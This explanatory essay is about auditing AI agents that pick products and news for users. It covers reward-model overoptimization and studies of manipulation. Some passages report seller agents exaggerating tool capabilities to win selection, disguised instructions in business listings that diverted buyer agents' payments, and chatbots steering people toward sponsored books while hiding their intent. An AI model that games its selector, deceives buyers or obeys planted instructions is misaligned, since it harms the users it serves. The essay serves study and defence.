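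To see by how much, write each score as the kettle's true value to Ana plus an error:

score = v + e

Suppose value v and error e are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores, v + e, have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 above the mean. Value and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that difference on average. The proxy's pick is therefore on average 1.25 better than a random kettle, and its score overstates its value by 1.25.

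With other spreads, the real share of the lead is Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(e)). If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the winning score leads by 3.95, of which 0.79 is real. A longer menu increases both the real part of the lead and the part due to error. With forty kettles and the original spreads, the lead is 3.06, half of which, 1.53, is real. Errors of this kind make the proxy overconfident, but the kettle with the highest score is still the best guess, and a longer menu still helps Ana.

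### When errors have heavy tails

Selection can also do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one fixed reward model in place of human judgment and trained others to imitate it. They then optimized against the imitations, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N (producing N candidates and keeping the one that scores highest). The fixed model's score rose at first and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising.

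Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out how the outcome depends on the errors. Suppose half of all kettles are good (worth 1) and half are bad (worth 0). The chance that a kettle with a given score is good depends on how common large errors are:

| Error in the score | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, spread 1 | 82% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
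| Laplace (thicker tails), scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Cauchy (very heavy tails), scale 1 | 71% | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Bell curve, spread 1 for good kettles and 2 for bad | 67% | 45% | 1.5% | almost 0% |

A bad kettle needs an error of 10 to score 10, and a good one needs an error of 9. If errors follow a bell curve, the larger error is so much rarer that a kettle that scores 10 is almost certainly good. With very heavy tails, the two errors are almost equally common, so the score is almost uninformative. In the last row, large errors occur mainly in the scores of bad kettles, so the highest scores belong to bad kettles. This could happen if sellers of bad kettles experiment more with their listings.

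Gui and colleagues prove that, as the menu grows, the value of the top-scored pick keeps improving in the first case, levels off in the second, and eventually returns to that of a random pick in the third. In the fourth, it can end up worse than a random pick. One simulated score of the fourth type produced worse-than-random picks even though its ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, reached 0.83.

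They also checked 13 real reward models on five kinds of task. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the answers in the top eighth by score were worse than the average answer, and all six involved writing code. With one of these models, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking at random. Such failures were rare, but nobody had written these programs to score well with the reward model.

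An ordinary match rate can hide the problem. When a model picks the best of 64 candidates, about half of its picks come from the top 1% of scores, which barely affect an average over all candidates. Gui and colleagues therefore look only at the top:

top excess = average true value of top-scored options − average true value of all options

If the result is negative, a random pick would serve the user better than a pick from the top band. They used this measure on half of their data to decide when to limit N, then tested the limits on the other half. In the six bad combinations, the limits raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always choosing from 32. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures almost as well, but it doesn't show which menu sizes are at risk. Neither measure can establish whether the proxy is reliable on menus longer than the ones tested.

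Another remedy is to distrust unfamiliar candidates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. Its prediction error is large on unusual answers, and they subtract that error from the score:

cautious score = score − λ × prediction error

They had a model of three billion parameters write up to 512 answers to each problem. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers at the best N and at 512:

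| Problems | Score alone | Score with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The network had trained only on school mathematics, and on the other two sets ignoring the reward model worked best. But caution would count against an article unlike anything Ana has read, even if she might enjoy it. It also offers less protection against a seller who learns to make a poor listing look familiar, which was not tested in the experiment.

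Weaker selection also helps. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a version of best-of-N that stays closer to the generator's usual output, and proves that this version's performance never falls as N grows.

How strongly a proxy should select also depends on how much information it has about its user. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the best achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, doubling the gain available from 100 comparisons would take about 100 million comparisons. The number of candidates worth searching grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons that bear on the menu. Their formula very closely fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but those models were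 trained on up to 300,000 comparisons, and a larger model made the choices in place of a human. The theory also assumes that the value of one option gives no information about the value of another. A proxy that can infer from one kettle that Ana likes steel can do better, but a few dozen choices are still a weak basis for searching thousands of listings.

### Sellers who learn what the proxy picks

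The errors so far have been accidents, but sellers can also cause them by testing listings on the proxies. Suppose a seller posts a kettle listing and counts how many proxies pick it. The seller changes the wording, counts again, and keeps whichever version sold more. After many rounds the listing suits the proxies very well, but the kettle hasn't changed. The seller can do this without seeing inside a proxy or intending to deceive anyone.

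This is worse than choosing from a menu that nobody has manipulated. Suppose the wording of a listing shifts its score by an error with a standard deviation of 1. A seller who tries 16 wordings and keeps the one that scores best gains 1.77 points on average. In the opening calculation, Ana's proxy chose among 16 different kettles, and half of the winner's lead was real. Here all 16 listings describe the same kettle, so none of the gain is real. A rival who tried only one wording would need a kettle 1.77 points better to draw level on average. If every seller put in the same effort, the gains would largely cancel, but the seller of a poor kettle has the most to gain from better wording.

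Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes this repeated adaptation from a single selection, since a trick that works can carry over to every later round. In Wahi's example, an automatic process rewrote a system's instructions to satisfy a language model acting as judge. The share of the system's explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new instructions adopted the judge's favoured vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. If the judge's maker fixes the judge, the process can begin again with the fixed version.

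A seller would gain little from finding wording that sways Ana's proxy alone, but much more if it also worked on a million other users of the same base model. In a reward model that adds a shared score to a personal one, any wording that raises the shared score raises the total for every user. Suppose a seller spends $500 finding wording that adds 0.5 to the shared score. Against an equally attractive rival, the seller's chance of being chosen rises from 50% to 62%. If the seller makes $10 on a kettle, that is an extra $1.20 per user on average, or about $120,000 across 100,000 users. Private adapters may not help much, since adapters fitted to different people share a large part of what they learn. One advantage of a shared model is that a single repair protects every user.

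In *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, Sun (2026) expects platforms to study agents' requests to infer what their users want, and warns that platforms or sellers may tune product data to mislead agents. If Ana's agent requests a durable steel kettle under $60, an honest seller can find her more easily, but a dishonest seller also learns what to claim about its kettle.

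### What a sentence in a listing can cost

ACES and ABxLab showed that badges and extra lines change what shopping agents buy. *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an audit from October 2026, measures how much more the buyer would pay as a result. The researchers showed a model two products matched on price, rating and specifications, one with an extra sentence. They raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The premium at that point is what the sentence is worth to the seller. They balanced the order of the products and ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines as the products.

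| Model | Strong popularity claim | Expert endorsement | Favourable framing of the same fact | Picked the dearer of two identical products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | over 110% | 1.9% | over 110% | 44% |

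The first three columns of figures are premiums for headphones. With GPT-4o, the popularity claim offset about $17 on a $130 pair. Some of that may not be a loss to the buyer, since a true claim of popularity may be evidence of quality. The framing column is easier to judge because both products had the same return rate, reported for one as the share of buyers who kept it and for the other as the share who sent it back. The whole premium was therefore for presentation.

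In the last column, one of two identical products cost 10% more. Nova Micro picked the more expensive one 44% of the time, so its enormous premiums in the other columns mostly reflect indifference to price. The table omits the seventh model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, because it chose the first product about 97% of the time and gave no usable premiums. A small proxy may resemble these small models more than it resembles GPT-4o, and they overpaid even without persuasion.

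With GPT-4o, six kinds of added sentence each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their premiums ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Counting how often the model picks the product with the extra sentence would have missed most of this difference. The premium also varied with truthful wording, from 2.3% to 8.0% across twelve rewrites of one full description. The audit covered only six pairs of products in each category, and the models had no profile of a particular buyer.

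### A market that stops being informative

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let the sellers adapt in *Toolflation*. They ran ten real data tools described as retrieving information from Amazon, and ten for Instagram, on 30 products or accounts each, so they knew which tools could answer each of 360 questions per platform. One agent wrote the description of each tool. It was told only that its objective was to be selected more often, and its instructions didn't mention honesty or exaggeration.

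In each of the 19 rounds of rewriting, the sellers saw one real output from their own tool, everyone's current descriptions, and how often buyers had picked each tool. They could then rewrite their own description in up to 300 characters. The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which saw only the descriptions, in random order.

Tang and colleagues tested sellers running on five models, and with every model the sellers began to claim that their tools provided information the tools usually failed to return. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild. In the 16 markets run with those four, buyers' success never ended more than seven points below its starting level. It ended higher in 11 of them, probably because the fuller descriptions helped buyers pick out the capable tools.

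With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, about half of the claims went beyond the output the seller had seen. Sellers also copied the most popular descriptions until all the descriptions looked alike. Buyers then chose the first tool listed on 61% to 79% of questions. On Amazon, the share of questions they got answered fell from 89% to about 30%, compared with 28% for random choice. On Instagram, it fell from 77% to 40%, compared with 35% for random choice. Tools that answered almost nothing, and that no buyer had picked at the start, received between a quarter and two fifths of the choices.

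A more careful buyer could not have done much better from the descriptions alone, because they no longer indicated which kettle was durable. Matching a proxy more closely to Ana would not solve this either. Even a proxy that weighted durability exactly as she does would lack that information.

In shorter reruns on Amazon, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools return made the exaggeration mild. But the vendor writes the seller's instructions and can leave that sentence out. Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms show each tool's description alongside a record of what the tool has returned. They also found that unsupported claims gave an early warning, rising above the highest level seen in the mild markets within three rewrites and no later than the round in which buyers' success first fell.

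The same descriptions can affect buyers very differently. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the Amazon listings, the most capable tool ended up with 90% of Claude Code's choices but only 8% of Codex's. Users whose proxies run on different base models are therefore harder to sway all at once.

### Manipulation and long menus

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which agents for invented customers look for restaurants or building contractors and negotiate with the businesses' agents. A purchase has value only if it meets every requirement:

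benefit = value of the order × (1 if everything fits, 0 if not) − price

The value of a purchase that fits the customer is set at twice the average price. If the average price is $20, a purchase that fits leaves the customer $20 better off after paying, and one that doesn't fit loses them $20, so one bad purchase cancels out a good one.

Some businesses put invented credentials, false popularity claims, alarming claims about competitors, or text disguised as instructions into their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two open models, with 4 and 20 billion parameters, were vulnerable to several of these tactics, and the disguised instructions often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business. GPT-4o is a large model, so size doesn't fully explain the vulnerability, but the 4-billion-parameter model's result should concern anyone building a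 proxy to run on a phone.

Even in honest markets, agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, which rewards businesses for answering quickly rather than for offering the best food or the lowest price. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A longer menu always helped in the opening calculation, where the proxy scored every option. But most of these agents contacted only a few businesses however many the search returned, so extra results added unsuitable offers without much extra comparison.

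### Sponsored persuasion aimed at people

A proxy might still protect Ana from something worse, which is manipulation by the generator it screens. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, and others talked to one of five leading language models.

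| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that promotes sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat that promotes them and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

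Conversation made little difference unless the model was instructed to persuade. Labels reduced the effect by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them were the best predictors of success, ahead of any praise for the sponsored ones.

If a proxy dealt with the seller's chatbot for Ana, she would never see the chatbot's sales pitch. The proxy could take each book's title, price and description from the catalogue and present them in the same format, so that no book got a duller summary than another. However, Salvi and colleagues did not test agents as buyers, and a proxy that converses with the chatbot may itself be persuaded.

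The experiment also offered participants a dollar in place of their book. About a third kept the book, and the rate did not differ significantly between conditions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. Since sponsorship was random, the sponsored books were no worse on average, and many people may have been content with them. Still, an auditor can't rely on Ana to feel cheated when something has steered her choice.

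### Testing for manipulation

The easiest test is to reword an option without changing its substance and see whether the proxy's pick changes. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes how his voting delegate changed its recommendation on a shareholder proposal whose substance had not changed.

If the proxy produces scores, the auditor can also measure how much wording affects them. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 across kettles and 0.5 across rewordings of the same kettle's listing, wording accounts for 0.5² / 1.41², or about an eighth, of the variance. If the errors follow a bell curve, it also accounts for about an eighth of the winning kettle's lead. The proxy can reduce this by averaging its scores over several rewordings, or by having every listing rewritten in one plain format before it chooses. If the proxy only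 picks, the auditor can raise the reworded kettle's price until the pick changes back, which measures the effect in dollars.

Rewording requires judging what counts as substance. A sentence about popularity might be empty praise to one buyer and useful evidence to another, and the rewriting model may drop a detail Ana cares about. The test also misses falsehoods. If a plastic kettle is listed as having a steel body, every faithful rewording will repeat the claim.

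The auditor can check whether high scores lead to good purchases by comparing the proxy's scores with Ana's later verdicts on its top-scored picks. Her verdicts can fall short of the scores even without manipulation. In the opening example, picks from a menu of 16 were only half as far above average as their scores indicated, and a longer menu would widen the gap. A gap that grows while the menus stay the same length is more suspicious, though a change in Ana's tastes or a model update could also cause it. Because people rarely notice steering, Ana should compare plain descriptions of the pick and some of the options it beat, not just say whether she is satisfied.

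That comparison needs options that the proxy didn't choose. Each morning, the proxy could pass on its five articles and one drawn at random from the other thirty-five, without marking which is which. If Ana rates the random articles as highly as the top-scored ones, the scores are adding nothing. Suppose her ratings out of ten have a standard deviation of 2. With 25 random articles and 25 top-scored ones, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.1 points, so a month of ratings would reveal a serious failure but not a mild one. Ana wouldn't want to receive randomly chosen products, so for purchases she would have to judge listings instead, and those may mislead her too. Some of the random options should come from outside the platform, because draws from its menu can't show what it left out.

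The auditor should keep the test menus secret from the generator. A seller who knows which listings the auditor will use can clean up only those, and a platform that can recognize test requests can answer them with an unusually good menu. The tests should therefore run on a copy of the proxy, away from the live platform. A published set of test menus will eventually stop being useful, because sellers and proxy makers can both tune their work to it.

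Secret menus made only of the auditor's own descriptions would miss the listings that sellers have adapted. To include those, the auditor can save copies of live listings and pair each one with a plain description of the same kettle. The proxy scores both, and the auditor repeats the test every few months with the same version of the proxy. If the live listings' scores rise relative to those of the plain descriptions while the kettles stay the same, the sellers are probably learning what the proxy rewards. This takes none of Ana's time and works for thousands of products at once.

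Someone still has to make sure that the plain descriptions are true. An auditor can weigh a kettle and check that it is steel on the day it arrives. Durability, which Ana wants most, may take years to check, and by then the seller may have replaced that kettle model.

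## Who can run an audit, and with what access

Ana knows which kettle she would have picked, but she can't see whether its seller paid the company that provides her proxy. The company can see the payment but doesn't know what she would have picked. No auditor has access to everything:

| | Ana | The proxy's provider | Outside researcher | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's blind choices | Yes | Only if she shares them | Only if she volunteers | Only if she volunteers |
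| The proxy's scores | If it runs on her device | Yes | If the provider agrees | On demand |
| Its weights and memory | Often just the written profile | Yes | Rarely | On demand |
| The full menu before screening | If she visits the platform herself | Yes | Through volunteers or test accounts | On demand |
| Payments from suppliers | Only what the provider discloses | Yes | Rarely | On demand |

What a regulator can demand depends on its legal powers, and it will seldom use them without suspecting a breach.

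Only Ana can make the blind choices, repeat them two weeks later, and say the next day which article she would rather have read. If the proxy runs on her device, she can also shuffle its menus and remove her profile. But she isn't a neutral judge. Participants in the lottery experiment did little better than chance at picking the agent that served them, and Ana may favor a product because she has already bought it. So she should set the pass marks before she sees any results.

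The provider can run every test that doesn't require answers from Ana, and it can do so for all its users at once. It also has the most to lose from a bad result, and it can choose to publish an average that hides the users it serves badly. Researchers can compare rival proxies, but they may lose the provider's cooperation if they publish a critical report. Regulators look for breaches of the law that affect consumers in general, and no law specifies which news a proxy should choose for Ana.

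Ana has almost no chance of detecting the effect of supplier payments. Suppose a commission changes her proxy's pick on one purchase in twenty, and each changed pick costs her $4. With 50 purchases a year, she loses $10, and a million such users lose $10 million. The provider, or a regulator with access to its systems, could run the same menus with the commission on and off. If the proxy normally gives the same pick every time, testing sixty menus gives a 95% chance of finding at least one change. This test will miss a preference that the provider trained into the model, because switching off the commission doesn't remove it.

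### AI agents as test accounts

Researchers who can't inspect a platform's recommender often open their own accounts and record what the platform shows them. The TikTok audit described earlier controlled its accounts with scripts. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used a language model instead. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting with the November 2024 US election. Each account had one of 14 written personas, based on census data and a survey of political types. GPT-4o read each post and decided, as that persona, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

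Eighty accounts shared each persona. Twenty of them gave X signs of the persona's own age, gender and location, and three other groups of twenty each changed one of these. The researchers then calculated, for each persona:

effect = average outcome with the detail changed − average outcome with the original detail

The effect of age is harder to isolate with real users, because a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old usually behave differently. Differences between their feeds could come from their behaviour or their ages.

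X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed. Changing an account's apparent age, gender or location made almost no difference on average, but the effects varied between personas, and opposite effects cancel out when averaged. Statistically significant effects on individual personas were about twice as common as chance would produce, so roughly half of them may be due to chance.

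An auditor could use this method to learn whether Ana's news platform offers different articles to people her age. Testing the proxy alone can't reveal that, because the platform has already chosen which articles the proxy can pick from.

Test accounts can't show that the platform or the proxy serves Ana well, because they have no interests beyond what their prompts describe. They don't regret an article the next day or give up cycling because of a bad knee. Morosini and colleagues argue that the language model's biases cancel out, since every account with the same persona shares them. This helps when the auditor compares two such accounts, but not when the auditor judges the quality of a single feed, because there is no second account to cancel the bias.

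Language models used as judges may also score replies too high. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* found that people judged personalized replies no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while language models gave the personalized replies inflated scores.

An audit centred on one real user tests the proxy on the person it chooses for, but the results are hard to validate or compare across users, because each user has different menus of options and a different idea of a good choice. Adding a few menus that all users share would make some comparison possible.

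### Loyalty and the law

A lawyer who trades shares on a client's information breaches a duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argues that companies behind AI agents should owe their users a similar duty. Existing agency law probably doesn't impose one, because it treats software as a tool and recognizes a company as someone's agent only if that person directly controls what the company does. Legislators or regulators would therefore have to create the duty.

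Under the proposal, companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent's decisions. They could not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They would need informed consent to use data from the agent's work for anything else, and certain high-stakes actions would require the user's prior approval.

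Disclosure alone would do little for Ana. She might learn that her provider earns commission on kettles, but she couldn't tell whether this had mattered without seeing the kettles it rejected. Genasci Smith and colleagues also doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, because users can't see the breach and each loses little, as in the $10 example. They would start with fields such as healthcare and finance, which would leave out Ana's kettles and news. The duty also concerns conflicts of interest more than competence, so a proxy that takes no commissions and follows majority taste could satisfy all four obligations.

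The brief also recommends digital identifiers, so that a bank or shop can verify which company runs an agent and what the user has authorized. The identifiers would help a regulator trace a harmful purchase. They could also help a seller recognize proxies and show them different listings, so an auditor would need to compare what identified agents see with what ordinary shoppers see.

As of August 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI agents. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, then a discussion draft, would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and ban agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense. The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, but the AI cases that the brief describes are about exaggerated marketing. FTC guidelines also call for disclosure of connections that might affect an endorsement's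 credibility. It is unclear how the agency would apply them to an agent that buys without showing the user a recommendation.

British rules are more specific. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. One example in the guidance resembles a shopping proxy, a service whose agent asks for customers' preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The results should match the customer's criteria, and the business should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results, and any links with suppliers.

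The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". It says that steering that harms consumers' economic interests is likely to be unlawful, and it lists audit logs among the safeguards for a shopping agent. The economic-harm standard fits a proxy that buys kettles better than one that picks news, because Ana loses sleep rather than money when she is shown a film-star profile.

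The European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced a proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Act would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty obligations. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal addresses AI agents acting on people's behalf but still leaves too much of the work to users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open how well it would protect consumers who use AI agents in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions, so the proposal was not binding. The EU's Digital Markets Act already forbids platforms from favouring their own offerings,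 but this applies only to platforms that the EU has designated.

These sources describe no rule in force that requires a provider to measure how well its proxy fits each user, publish a match rate, or give users and researchers a copy to test. The CMA's advice to check results against the customer's criteria comes closest, but it covers only what customers say they want.

### Moving the proxy to the user's side

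If Ana runs the proxy herself, she can see its scores and memory and make copies for testing. If she also chooses software whose maker takes no commissions, she removes one conflict of interest. But the platform still writes the menu, and a company trained the underlying model.

A user-side proxy can improve the menu with only the access of an ordinary visitor. Sato also tested the film recommender described earlier on household goods, where the goal was a list of ten products, five below $19.99 and five at or above it. The simulated shop's own list met this goal for 16% of users, and Sato's list met it for 64%. Allowing more page visits didn't raise the success rate much above 60%, probably because the language model had to guess prices from product names.

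Opening eight extra pages per recommendation takes time and burdens the shop. Sato suggests searching saved pages from the user's ordinary visits instead, but those contain only what the platform has already shown the user. The experiments used a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so a user-side proxy doesn't necessarily keep Ana's data on her phone.

Ana also needs to be able to switch providers. *Agentic AI and consumers* warns that people may struggle to move an agent's memory to a competing provider. A written profile is easy to move, but an adapter fits one base model and is generally useless with another.

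### Asking several platforms at once

A user-side proxy could also send Ana's request to competing platforms. Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, simulated this with requests based on Amazon reviews. Each of six platforms offered one product with an explanation, and an agent shortlisted three for a simulated customer. Each request had a target, a product the real reviewer had rated highly. The target reached the agent nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 20% when the customer entered one platform at random. Much of this gap comes from the simulation's design, because on average only 1.5 of the six platforms stocked any given product, and a platform that stocked the target usually offered it.

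Adding platforms eventually reduced purchases of the target product. Increasing the number of platforms from six to 24 raised the product's chance of reaching the agent by 8 points, but customers bought it 13 points less often because more products competed for the three places. Platforms that wrote confident, one-sided explanations made up a third of the market but took 73% to 78% of the first places. Their share fell to between 36% and 41% when the agent recorded how each platform's earlier claims compared with the customer's reviews after purchase.

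Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, analyse this kind of record mathematically. If a product is worth r to the user, on a scale from 0 to 1, the platform describes it as worth

claim = r + λ · (1 − r)

where λ measures exaggeration. The agent subtracts a correction from each platform's claims. After each purchase, it updates the correction for the platform it bought from:

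new correction = old correction + η · (claim − r − old correction)

Suppose Ana's first purchase is a kettle worth 0.6 to her, and the platform claimed a value of 0.8. If η is 0.5, her proxy will subtract 0.1 from that platform's next claim. After a second purchase with the same gap between claim and value, it will subtract 0.15.

Without corrections, the model has an equilibrium in which every platform claims the maximum and the agent can only choose at random. With corrections, users can be sure of doing at least as well on average as on their original platforms once each has made enough purchases. If η is 1, so that each correction relies only on the latest purchase, it is enough that

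purchases ≥ n / (G − δ/(2ν))

Here n is the number of platforms, G is the average gain from comparing them if all claims were accurate, δ is how much a platform's overstatement can vary, and ν is how random the agent's choices are. The guarantee holds only if G is larger than δ/(2ν). If G is 0.1 and overstatement is constant, the guarantee requires 60 purchases with six platforms and 120 with twelve. With the same G and the paper's usual ν of 0.1, there is no guarantee once δ reaches 0.02.

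Users may benefit much sooner than the formula guarantees. In one simulated market, a clear gain appeared after 128 purchases, although the formula guaranteed one only after 1,465. In the main simulation with 16 platforms, users had gained an average of 0.048 after 4,096 purchases, but about a third were still worse off than on their original platform. With Amazon products there was no clear average gain, partly because the other platforms offered less additional benefit.

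The model assumes that the agent learns a product's exact worth after each purchase. Ana can judge an article the same evening, but she can't judge a kettle's durability that soon. Pooling records across users would speed up this learning, since a platform in the model exaggerates equally to everyone, but users would have to share their purchase histories. The agent also reveals what Ana wants to the six companies whose platforms it asks.

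### An audit for Ana

Ana's audit should begin with the tests that need no choices from her, so that a bad proxy can fail before she has spent much time on it. The plan below covers news and uses two-article menus saved over the past month. Purchases need a separate audit, because a proxy can do well on one and badly on the other.

| Test | Answers from Ana | Queries | Stop delegating if |
|---|---|---|---|
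| Ask who pays the provider, and read the profile | 0 | 0 | The provider won't say |
| Run 250 menus, then 50 of them four more times, twice in each order | 0 | 450 | Order changes the pick on more than 10 of the 50 |
| Remove the profile on 100 menus, then substitute a similar invented reader's | 0 | 200 | Removing it changes fewer than 5 picks |
| Reword 50 menus in two ways each | 0 | 100 | Wording changes the pick on more than 10 |
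| Ban a topic on a copy of the proxy | 0 | 300 | The copy picks that topic more than 3 times |
| Choose blind on 50 menus where the proxy rejected the popular article | 50 | 0 | Ana picks the popular article on 32 or more |
| Say the next day which article she would rather have read, for 25 of those menus | 25 | 0 | She goes against the proxy on 18 or more |

At one second each, the 1,050 queries take about 18 minutes. Ana's 75 answers take about an hour and a quarter at a minute each, and she should spread them over mornings and nights.

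When Ana reads the profile, she should look for conclusions based on too little evidence. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, these made up 53.9% of the inferred facts that annotators were unsure about. One model inferred from a single translation request that a user was learning French.

The limits for the first five tests are matters of judgement. The last two are based on the odds that a fair coin would land heads at least 32 times in 50 tosses, which is about 3%, and at least 18 times in 25, which is about 2%.

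The blind test uses only menus where the proxy rejected the popular article, because a feed of popular picks would do equally well on the others. If the proxy departs from the popular choice on fewer than 50 of the 250 menus, it adds little to such a feed. If Ana agrees with the proxy on 32 or more of the 50, its departures probably reflect her taste. A score from 19 to 31 is inconclusive. Proxy B from the earlier example was right on 23 of every 40 departures, so it would reach 32 only about one time in five. After an inconclusive result, Ana should let the proxy suggest articles without hiding the rest, and try another 50 menus.

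How much privacy a user loses in an audit depends on where the proxy runs. If it runs on her phone, no one else sees the queries. If it runs on the provider's server, the provider would see that she is running an audit and could treat those requests differently. Her own answers disclose her politics and what she reads late at night. She can keep them on her phone and give an auditor only the totals, but the auditor must then trust her figures. The provider shouldn't get the answers while she still needs them for testing.

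If the proxy passes, Ana can continue with about five random blind checks a week and stop delegating if the drift score described earlier reaches 20. For purchases, she should also count the cost of mistakes. Suppose choosing a product herself takes 20 minutes, which she values at $5. She makes blind choices on 40 random purchase menus, then looks at the proxy's picks and says what she would pay to swap each for her own. If she would pay $40 each to swap five of them and nothing for the rest, the average loss is $5, the same amount the proxy saves her. If the average loss is higher, she should choose products herself.
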